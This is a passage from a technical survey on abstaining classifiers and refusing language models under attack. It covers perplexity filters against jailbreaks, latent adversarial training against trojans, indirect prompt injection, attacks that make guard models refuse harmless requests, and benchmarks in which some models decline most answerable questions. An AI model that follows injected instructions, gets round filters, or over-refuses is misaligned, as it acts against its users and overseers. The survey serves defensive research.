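2. Pick one block at random to be the ordinary one, and inject all the others. The learner sees the same thing whichever block it is.

A refusal is penalised only if the current block is the ordinary one, so its expected penalty is 1/1,000. Answering 0 has a similar risk until the one input with the label 1 has turned up, and what the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next. Either choice therefore has an expected penalty of at least about 1/1,000 per round, so the total over a million rounds is of order 1,000. Edelman and Goel also gave the first method for straight-line boundaries in the plane that works without knowing the distribution, with a total error of about $T^{2/3}$.

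Also in February 2026, Yu and Blanchard, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave a method, AbstainBoost, for every class of finite VC dimension. It doesn't need to know the distribution, but the attacker must fix the injected inputs in advance. For any $a$ between 0 and 1/3 that the designer chooses, the number of mistakes is at most of order $T^{3a}$, and the expected number of ordinary inputs refused is at most of order

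$$d^2(\ln T)^{5/3}\,T^{1-a}$$

Both grow more slowly than the stream when $a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1/3, so the error rate eventually approaches zero, though this can take a long time. With $a=1/4$, $d=1$ and a hidden constant of 1, the limit on refusals exceeds the total number of inputs until there are about half a billion of them. Yu and Blanchard also proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, any learner can face an attacker who causes either about $T^a$ mistakes or about $T^{1-a}$ refusals, so reducing one must increase the other. For linear classifiers and some other classes, their method also works against attackers who adapt to the learner's answers. It is not known whether this is possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

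All of these results assume perfect labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extended the model to labels with random errors. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels, adaptive attackers and an unknown distribution together. The number of ordinary inputs refused and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best function in the class both grow more slowly than the length of the stream. The result covers linear classifiers and feed-forward networks whose units switch between two fixed outputs.

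### The price of refusing more

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a trade-off for a classifier with two classes and a fixed boundary between them. The classifier's *nominal error* is the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses or gets wrong, and its *adversarial error* is the share of attacked inputs that it answers wrongly. However the designer chooses the region in which the classifier refuses, enlarging that region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

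The proof works by counting errors in the added region. Ordinary inputs there that the classifier used to label correctly now count as errors, while those it mislabelled already did. Attacked inputs there that used to cause errors no longer do. If 3% of all ordinary inputs fall in the added region and were labelled correctly, and 10% of all attacked inputs fall there and were labelled wrongly, the nominal error rises by 3 percentage points and the adversarial error falls by 10.

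The theorem only compares a region with a larger one that contains it. A designer who moves the region elsewhere, or retrains the network, may reduce both errors, so the trade-off is not an argument against generic regularisation. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues derived a condition that the best region must satisfy. The ratio between the density of attacked inputs that would cause mistakes and the density of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right must be the same at each of the region's edges. To use that condition, a designer has to know where the attacked inputs will fall, and a designer facing an unanticipated attack does not know this.

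### From the theorems to a deployed network

Rejectron's guarantee requires too much data to be useful for large networks. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a VC dimension of one million, the balanced limit on mistakes and refusals drops below 100% only with more than 50 million training examples and as many test inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Real networks often generalise much better than such bounds imply, but trust in them then rests on measurements rather than the theorem.

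The search in step 2 can also fail, because training a deep network doesn't reliably find the function with the fewest mistakes. If the search misses a classifier that disagrees with $h$, the algorithm may stop while many mistakes remain.

Waiting for a batch suits some uses, such as a nightly scan of uploaded pictures, but not a car's vision system. Kalai and Kanade's method can judge a single new input by swapping it into a saved batch, but only if it comes from the same source as the batch. An attacker who changes tactics after the batch is saved breaks that condition. The sequential setting requires true labels, at least for the inputs the model answered, and most deployed classifiers never receive them. The strongest sequential bound also requires the learner to calculate exact probabilities under the distribution of ordinary inputs, which nobody can do for photographs.

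Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees only limit the number of mistakes. A limit of 0.9% on a million test inputs permits 9,000 mistakes, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest counts a defence as broken after one. Not penalising refusals of injected inputs also gives an attacker a way to stop a system from working.

None of these guarantees covers a network that thresholds its own confidence or was trained with a generic penalty. Rejectron rejects an input when another classifier that fits the training data equally well would label it differently. Of the commonly used scores, ensemble disagreement is the closest to this, but an ensemble's members are whatever networks training happened to produce, and they may all make the same mistake. The theorem requires a deliberate search for the classifier that disagrees most on the new batch of inputs. A designer could approximate that search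 by training a copy of the network to keep its answers on the training data and change them on the new batch.

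## Refusing unusual prompts in language models

Every model described so far chooses its answer from a fixed list. A chatbot built on a large language model writes free text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so no single output probability gives the model's confidence in its answer. If a model gives "March 4" a probability of 0.4 and "the 4th of March" another 0.4, the date has a combined probability of 0.8, but neither wording would pass a threshold of 0.5.

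Limits on the norm of a perturbation don't carry over to language models either. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check prompts before the model processes them, so an attacker gains little by making changes invisible. They limit the attacker's computing budget instead, which is a real constraint because the attacks they studied took at least 100,000 times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

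A chatbot also has three different grounds for refusing, and a prompt can provide one of them without the others:

| Prompt | Unusual prompt | Uncertain answer | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long line of computer code to tidy up | Yes | No | No |
| "When is this little-known researcher's birthday?" | No | Yes | No |
| A plainly worded request for help with a burglary | No | No | Yes |

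Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call the second ground epistemic abstention and the third safety refusal. In three model families, they found the two correspond to different but overlapping patterns of internal activity. Weakening a model's tendency to abstain also made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise have declined. Anyone who adjusts how often a model says "I don't know" should therefore retest its safety refusals.

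### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter deals only with unusual prompts. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the *perplexity* of a prompt with $t$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The filter refuses any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model assigns a prompt's four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of the reciprocal, 10,000, which is 10. This means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be 100.

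*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, because perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, not what the text asks for.

The first tests were on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In 2023 the newest jailbreaks came from search programs and contained long strings of gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 of them and compared them with nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than attacks,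 especially short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. A filter using the best single threshold, about 1,000, would refuse the film review with the typo.

A classifier that used both perplexity and length did better than a plain perplexity threshold, because the attacks were long and many of the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were short. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of regular text. The classifier had learned from examples that this particular attack makes prompts long, so it depends more on anticipating the attack than a plain threshold does.

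Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through and leaves the chatbot to refuse them. Across five chatbots, the filter missed at most 1% of the machine-made attacks. It also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model that computed the perplexity.

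A second version checks ten tokens at a time, because averaging over a long prompt can obscure a strange passage. If 39 tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and one has a probability of one in a million, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 13, but the ten-token window containing the unlikely token has a perplexity of 32. This version flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions.

Those false alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and flags 6.3% of the rest will stop about 64 prompts per 1,000, of which 63 are harmless. Jain and colleagues considered dropping so many prompts untenable and suggested passing flagged ones to other defences. They found that the filter stayed useful against attackers who knew about it, but attributed this to the weak text-search programs of the time and left open whether better ones would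 change the result.

Attacks have since become more fluent. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks, because perplexity filters are now an established defence. Some newer detectors, such as that in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, score each token instead of the whole prompt. This can locate a strange string more precisely, but it doesn't help with prompts that have no strange tokens. The hypothesis that unanticipated attacks look unusual was therefore true of one generation of machine-made jailbreaks, but never of handwritten ones.

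### Latent adversarial training

Label smoothing and the other generic penalties act on the outputs, weights or training examples of a classifier. Their nearest counterpart for language models is *latent adversarial training* (LAT), which perturbs the numbers inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it against failures for which the training included no examples. Let $f_{\theta_1}$ be the part of the network that turns an input into the activations of some middle layer, and $g_{\theta_2}$ the part that turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

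$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the same except that it adds $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$. A designer using LAT still has to choose a layer, a norm and a limit, but doesn't have to specify how an attacker might change the input.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's activations directly because many different inputs may cause the same internal change. It isn't meant to stop attackers who can change activations themselves, which real attackers can't do. Suppose one activation tracks whether a text describes an injury. Many rewordings could lower it, and input-based training would have to find them one by one, whereas LAT can lower the activation directly. However, LAT also tries some activations that no real input can produce, so part of the training may guard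 against failures that could never happen.

Casper and colleagues first planted eight *trojans* (hidden triggers that produce a particular wrong output) in each network. They then continued training on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the numerical codes for the words, since words can't change by small amounts. The table compares LAT with adversarial training. Each percentage is how much more LAT improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness.

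| Task | Failures left out of training | LAT compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 18 attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* | 68% greater improvement |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Trojans triggered by patches, or by natural features | 68% and 1.5% greater |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | Misleading texts written by people | 1.1% greater |
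| Detecting descriptions of injuries | Trojans | 1.0% greater |
| Generating text with Llama-2-7B-chat | Undesirable text | About equal on one dataset, better on another |
| Generating text with Llama-2-7B-chat | Trojans | Better on one dataset, worse on another |

The large gains are all on images, where training on norm-bounded attacks usually made the network more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks. The gains on text are small or inconsistent, and in some text-generation runs all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. If that comparison used the held-out attacks, those attacks were not entirely unforeseen.

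The experiments did not test jailbreaks or measure whether the networks became less confident when they failed. The results are therefore evidence about whether LAT reduces mistakes, and do not show whether it would help a model to refuse.

Later work moved towards specifying the harm. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent adversarial training that directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. Its designers have to foresee those behaviours, but not the prompts that will cause them.

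### Abstaining from uncertain answers

An ordinary, harmless prompt can have no reliable answer. For example, a chatbot can't work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed by body weight without knowing how much the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Some are mathematics and science problems with the background deleted.

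Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to how often a model rightly abstained. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, or invented the missing information, and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this. A prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched people's 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

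Not all newer models improved. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. Three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained about equally often, and more reasoning effort lowered the rate. On average, six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't in the picture, but on 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object.

The latest models can be very cautious when they have an explicit way to decline. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026, three times each, with and without an "I don't know" option:

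| Model | Right when forced to choose | Declined when allowed | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost always right when it answered, but it declined most of the questions that it could have got right. Its coverage was only 3.6%, so its accuracy shows that a language model can pick out a few safe answers, but is little evidence of how well it would do at a setting where it answered more questions.

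A high abstention rate can also reflect a general tendency to decline questions, whether or not they can be answered. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models declined between 0% and 63.0% of Arctic science questions whose options included the right answer. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for only two models. Most of the variation came from differences in the models' general tendency to abstain. A test that reported only refusals of unanswerable questions would give the best score to the model most inclined to abstain.

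### Confidence targets

One reason models guess is that tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can never lower the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a *confidence target* $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

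$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when $p>t$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct and $t$ is the confidence target. A mistake loses 9 points with a target of 0.9 and 3 points with a target of 0.75 (the paper prints 2). This is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of $1-t$. Because the target is in the instructions, evaluators can vary it and check whether the model's error rate changes with it, without extracting a probability from free text.

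Some models already behave as if they had a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) corrected GPT-4o's answer probabilities to match its accuracy and found that they predicted when it would abstain. GPT-4o declined to answer half of the time when its confidence was 77%, although nobody had given it a target. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 3.3 points for a wrong answer.

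Training a model to follow such a rule is harder than writing one. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for falling back on a safe option and 0 for an error. In a maze task, standard reinforcement learning produced a model that always fell back at every tested $c$ of 0.3 or more, and one that almost never did at 0.1. Once a model nearly always falls back, it makes too few attempts to learn that trying could pay off. They therefore maximise a different quantity, where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ that of an error:

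$$(1-c)\ln p_S+c\,\ln(1-p_E)$$

The first term goes to negative infinity as $p_S$ approaches zero, so if a model only falls back, training keeps pushing it to try again. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting ($c=0.8$) reduced errors from 79.1% of attempts to 8.9%, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. A phrase in the prompt sets the level of caution, so one model can serve several purposes.

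If the ordinary model never declined, these figures mean that the cautious model solved about 18% of problems, got 9% wrong and declined 73%. A third of its answers were wrong, even though, with a fallback worth 0.8, it should answer only when its chance of success is above 80%. None of these abstention studies included an attacker trying to make the model confident in a wrong answer.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

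The right amount of caution depends on the use, which suggests varying the threshold by topic. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, compared fixed thresholds with ones that vary with the topic and the user's record. They report that false alarms fell from 15 to 3, while the share of unsafe prompts the system stopped rose from 80% to 98%.

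The evidence is weak. With fixed thresholds, 75% of refusals were correct and 15 were false alarms, which implies 45 correct refusals and only about 56 unsafe prompts in the whole test. The result also conflicts with the stated rule that the system refuses when a safety score is below the threshold. The adaptive system raised the threshold for medicine from the fixed 0.6 to 0.95, so it should have refused more medical prompts, but false alarms in medicine reportedly fell from 15% to 2%.

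The system also combines five detectors, covering safety, confidence, limits of knowledge, tone and repetition, and refuses if any of them triggers. Because this mixes the grounds for refusal, the totals can't show which kind of refusal improved.

### Classifiers for described harms

Perplexity and confidence cannot identify forbidden requests, because a harmful prompt may be fluent and the model may have high confidence in its answer. Developers therefore describe the categories of harm to block, gather examples of forbidden and permitted text in each, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The system refuses when the classifier's estimated probability that a prompt or draft answer is harmful exceeds a threshold.

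Unlike training on one attack, such a classifier requires its designers to foresee the harm rather than the attack itself, and they can hope that it will recognise that harm in new wording. It can therefore catch fluent prompts that a perplexity filter would accept, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a harm that nobody described. Its false alarms also differ. Perplexity filters flag code and typos, while Sharma and colleagues describe content filters that wrongly flag clinical terms or fictional violence as harmful.

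How well a model recognises attacks in new wording depends on the examples it was trained on. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, warns that training a model on handwritten attacks may not protect it against unseen ones, even in the same scenario. The Gemini developers responded by training on a much broader range of automatically generated attacks. This widens the range of attacks the designers anticipate, much as perceptual adversarial training did for images.

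Some attacks provide none of the three grounds for refusing. In an indirect *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. An injected request to forward a message is ordinary text, the model knows how to carry it out, and no content policy forbids it. The request is wrong only because the user didn't make it. A defence against this has to track who gave each instruction, which a score for strangeness, doubt or harmful content doesn't do.

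*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, objects that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, which makes threats look more severe than they are in practice, while holding defences to a standard that few can meet. This is a good reason not to treat success rates from such tests as forecasts of everyday harm, but it doesn't justify skipping adaptive tests.

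## Running the defence after deployment

Attack tests are poor predictors of everyday harm, partly because they usually count each input once. In a deployed system, an attacker can send one successful input thousands of times, and someone has to handle every input the model refuses.

### Repeating one mistake

The repeated-mistake attack that Goodfellow described in 2019 needs no gradients and no altered pictures. If the model makes confident mistakes on a share $r$ of ordinary inputs, the attacker finds one after $1/r$ tries on average and then keeps sending it. Out of $m$ queries, the share of errors is then roughly

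$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}$$

With an error rate $r$ of 2% and 10,000 queries, the error rate under attack is 99.5%. If a confidence threshold stops 19 of every 20 mistakes, $r$ falls to 0.1% and the search takes 1,000 tries instead of 50, but the error rate under attack is still 90%. By this formula, holding the error rate under attack to 5% requires an $r$ of about 0.01%.

The formula is too kind to the defender when mistakes are rare. It uses the average length of the search, but some attackers find a mistake early and repeat it for longer. Averaging the error rate over all possible searches gives approximately

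$$1-\frac{1-e^{-rm}}{rm}$$

| Confident mistakes on ordinary inputs | Average search | Error rate, Goodfellow's formula | Error rate, averaged over searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 tries | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0105% | 9,500 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | – | 4.8% |

Holding the error rate to 5% over a deployment of 10,000 queries therefore requires a model that makes no more than about one confident mistake per 100,000 inputs. Over a million queries, the same model's error rate would return to 90%.

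Randomising the answers doesn't solve the problem. If the right class is not the most probable answer for some input, the model gets that input wrong at least half of the time, and the attacker can keep sending it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has to search longer. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance that each try succeeds by dividing the error rate $r$ by the number of classes, so at an error rate of 2% the search takes about 500 tries with ten classes and 50,000 with a thousand.

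The setting also affects how freely an attacker can test inputs. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded gate risks arrest at every attempt, while someone trying to get a faked video past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts and spread whichever one passes. An attacker with their own copy of the model can search in private and then send the real system only inputs that it gets wrong.

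### Refusing repeats

Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", even if it can abstain. To show that a changing model can do better, he proposed a toy defence that remembers every input and refuses any it has seen before. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, and so cannot keep the model's error rate above $r$.

Goodfellow himself set out the defence's obvious weaknesses. Ordinary users repeat inputs too, for example when two people receive the same email and both ask whether it is spam. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and a defender who responds by refusing near matches will refuse more ordinary inputs. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and send each one once. Goodfellow hoped for models whose decisions change unpredictably enough that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, but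 he did not have such a model.

Other researchers have developed the idea of refusing near matches. An attacker who can't see a model's gradients usually has to send many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to detect this pattern, and also introduced attacks designed to hide it. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries on CIFAR-10, so a persistent attacker could continue from other accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight's own method cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

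That success depended on attackers who didn't adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the direction and size of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to match. Harmless queries can also match by accident. Goodfellow's attacker would escape notice during the search even without adapting, because the attacker tries unrelated ordinary inputs, which don't resemble each other.

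### Forcing the model to refuse

An attacker can exploit a model that readily refuses by making it refuse inputs that it should answer, an attack called *forced abstention*. Most robustness scores do not measure this unless they include a rejection loss.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured this in *ConfGuard* on a system that schedules engine maintenance, using simulated sensor data. A network estimates how many cycles of use an engine has left. A monitor refers the decision to a human planner if the estimate departs too far from the physical rule that remaining life never rises, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. On ordinary data, the monitor referred 2.7% of decisions. When the team fitted a perturbation of the sensor readings to trigger the monitor, the figure rose to 96.1%. They price each referral at $45 for half an hour of a planner's time, so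 referrals under attack cost about $43 per decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues have no defence against this attack, but argue that it is at least "loud", because the operator finds out that something is wrong, whereas an attacker who quietly changes decisions can go unnoticed. The operator can also compare the referral rate with the monitor's normal rate, and a much higher rate across a whole fleet is evidence of an attack. They have not yet built or tested an alarm based on the referral rate.

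A stealthier attack succeeded against the same system. The monitor compares each estimate with the recent ones it accepted, so an attacker can shift that history a little at a time. The attack made the system order urgent maintenance on 63.8% of the readings from healthy engines, and the monitor never raised an alarm before the first harmful decision.

Forced abstention can also be hard to recognise as an attack. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. In its scenario, an attacker posts subtly altered photographs of pets or landscapes online, and people who download them and include them in harmless requests are refused. The attacker can't know what text will accompany a picture, so the method moves the picture's internal features towards those of many unsafe images at once. With full access to the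 guard models, the attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time.

The refused requests would come from genuine users, and the filter would look oversensitive to the operator. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off. Shi and colleagues also call the threat unexplored, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already described a text version, in which the attacker inserts a short string into the template that surrounds every user's request.

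*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) targets human moderators' trust in tampering detectors. The attack adds words to a text until a detector reports tampering, while the classifier still labels the text correctly. A moderator who checks the flag finds hate speech that the classifier had already identified, and concludes that the detector is unreliable. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset. These figures count every flag as an error even though someone had tampered with the text, but the flags waste the moderator's time either way. A simple check on the classifier's confidence repaired much of the damage.

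If a system sends difficult inputs to one of several experts, an attacker can also steer those inputs to the wrong expert, as *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes.

### The workload of false alarms

Refusals are a burden even when nobody forces them. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, ten of them attacks, and refuses all ten along with 1% of ordinary inputs. If $a$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $c$ the share of attacks that the system refuses and $f$ the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses, the share of refused inputs that are attacks is

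$$\frac{ac}{ac+(1-a)f}$$

| Ordinary inputs refused | False alarms per day | Attacks among refused inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

At one minute each, 10,000 false alarms take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. Arunkumar and colleagues allow half an hour each, which would require 625 people. The load falls only if the system raises fewer false alarms, because the table already assumes that it catches every attack. With the same score, that means lowering the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

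Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Data cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) support this. At one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks, a tenth of the share in the table's first row. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), security staff said that most false alarms were correct reports of unusual activity with a legitimate explanation. A confidence threshold may similarly refuse a strange but harmless photograph. However, a 2019 study mentioned in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) argued that false alarms had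 no significant effect on the centres it examined.

People also become worse at spotting attacks when attacks are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in radiologists and airport screeners too. If reviewers missed 30% of the attacks in the example above, three of the ten would get through after the model had correctly refused them. Planting known attacks in the queue may help by making attacks less rare, and it also measures how many the reviewers miss.

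Refusals tend to come in bursts, so a review team large enough for an average day can still fall far behind. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 refusals an hour and normally receive 417. If the refusal rate rises from 1% to 5% for two hours, about 3,170 refusals pile up, and clearing them takes another 38 hours after the rate returns to normal.

This happened to the driverless-taxi company Waymo in December 2025, without any attacker. A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The company paused the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety,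 told Fortune (2025) this was an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have stopped sooner.

### Fallbacks, labels and rate limits

The blackout shows why designers should choose a fallback that remains safe when many inputs trigger it at once. One car that stops to ask for help is a nuisance, but many stopping at the same time can block a city's streets. A spam filter can treat the messages it abstains on as spam, but an attacker who forces it to abstain on genuine mail can then hide that mail. Designers also need a rule for when the review queue is full. If the system accepts whatever the staff can't check, an attacker can flood the queue and then send a harmful input that nobody reviews.

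Staff can label some of the refused inputs and use them for retraining, which Goodfellow suggested as a way for a changing model to learn the right answers. But refused inputs are the ones that failed to fool the model, so to find confident mistakes, staff must also check answers that the model gave. Random sampling is much better at catching repeated attacks than the first successful one. A random sample of 1,000 from a million inputs has only about a 1% chance of including any of ten attacks. If an attacker repeats one mistake until it makes up 1% of the traffic, a sample of the same size will contain about ten copies.

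Rate limits slow an attacker's search for inputs that the model gets confidently wrong. If one input in 1,000 produces a confident mistake, an attacker limited to 100 queries a day needs ten days on average to find one, while most ordinary users would never notice the limit. With 100 accounts, the attacker needs less than two and a half hours. Rate limits don't slow an attacker who searches on their own copy of the model.

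### Recovering from a new attack

If some unanticipated attack will eventually succeed, designers should also plan how to recover. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed *adversarial resilience* as a goal, noting that the best defence in a broad benchmark had kept only 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack. A defence is resilient if it meets four conditions when a new attack appears:

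- Its error rate on earlier attacks stays below a limit $\delta_k$.
- Its error rate on the new attack stays below a looser limit $\delta_u$ from the start.
- Within a time $\Delta t$, an updated model brings the error rate on all attacks, including the new one, below $\delta_k$.
- Its error rate on ordinary inputs stays below a limit $\delta_c$ throughout.

For example, a designer might tolerate a 20% error rate on known attacks and 50% on a new one, and allow a week to reduce the new attack's rate to 20%.

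Meeting these conditions is difficult. The defender sees the attacked input but not the original or the right label, and most robust training needs at least one of them. Training also usually needs many examples. An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can send some that spoil the update, and the updated model may lose its resistance to older attacks. The position paper also proposes an easier problem, in which the defender knows how the new attack works, perhaps because researchers have published it. The defender can then apply the attack to labelled training pictures, which avoids missing labels and spoiled updates.

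Dai and colleagues tested this easier version in their 2025 work on penalising changes in the logits. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_2$ changes, then updated them with a spatial attack:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the spatial attack before the update | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy under the spatial attack after the update | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack before the update | 69.7% | 69.8% |
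| Accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack after the update | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| Hours of initial training | 8.7 | 17.2 |
| Hours for the update | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The penalty doubled the initial training time, but it gave the network some protection before the update and preserved more of its old resistance afterwards. A further update, against $\ell_\infty$ changes, cut accuracy under the spatial attack to 11.2% without the penalty and 47.3% with it. Including the old attacks in each update also limits forgetting. Without the penalty, this kept accuracy under the spatial attack at 56.7%, but the update took 5.6 hours instead of 1.6.

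Retraining from scratch may still produce a better network. Retraining on the worst of four attacks for each picture took 61 hours, and the resulting network classified 37.4% of pictures correctly under all four. Successive updates with the penalty took 27 hours and reached 34.9%. Retraining also did better than updating on two other datasets.

The hours spent on an update are probably a small part of the recovery time in practice, because somebody first has to notice the attack and work out how it works. These networks also couldn't refuse inputs. With a threshold added, designers would have to reset it after every update, because updates change a network's confidences and thresholds often fail to transfer.

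### Signs that the defence is failing

Operators can watch for several warnings:

- **The refusal rate jumps.** If a million independent inputs produce 10,000 refusals on an average day, chance alone will rarely push the total above 10,300. A larger rise may come from forced abstention or from an ordinary change such as a power cut.
- **Many users have the same harmless input refused.** Somebody may have spread an altered picture.
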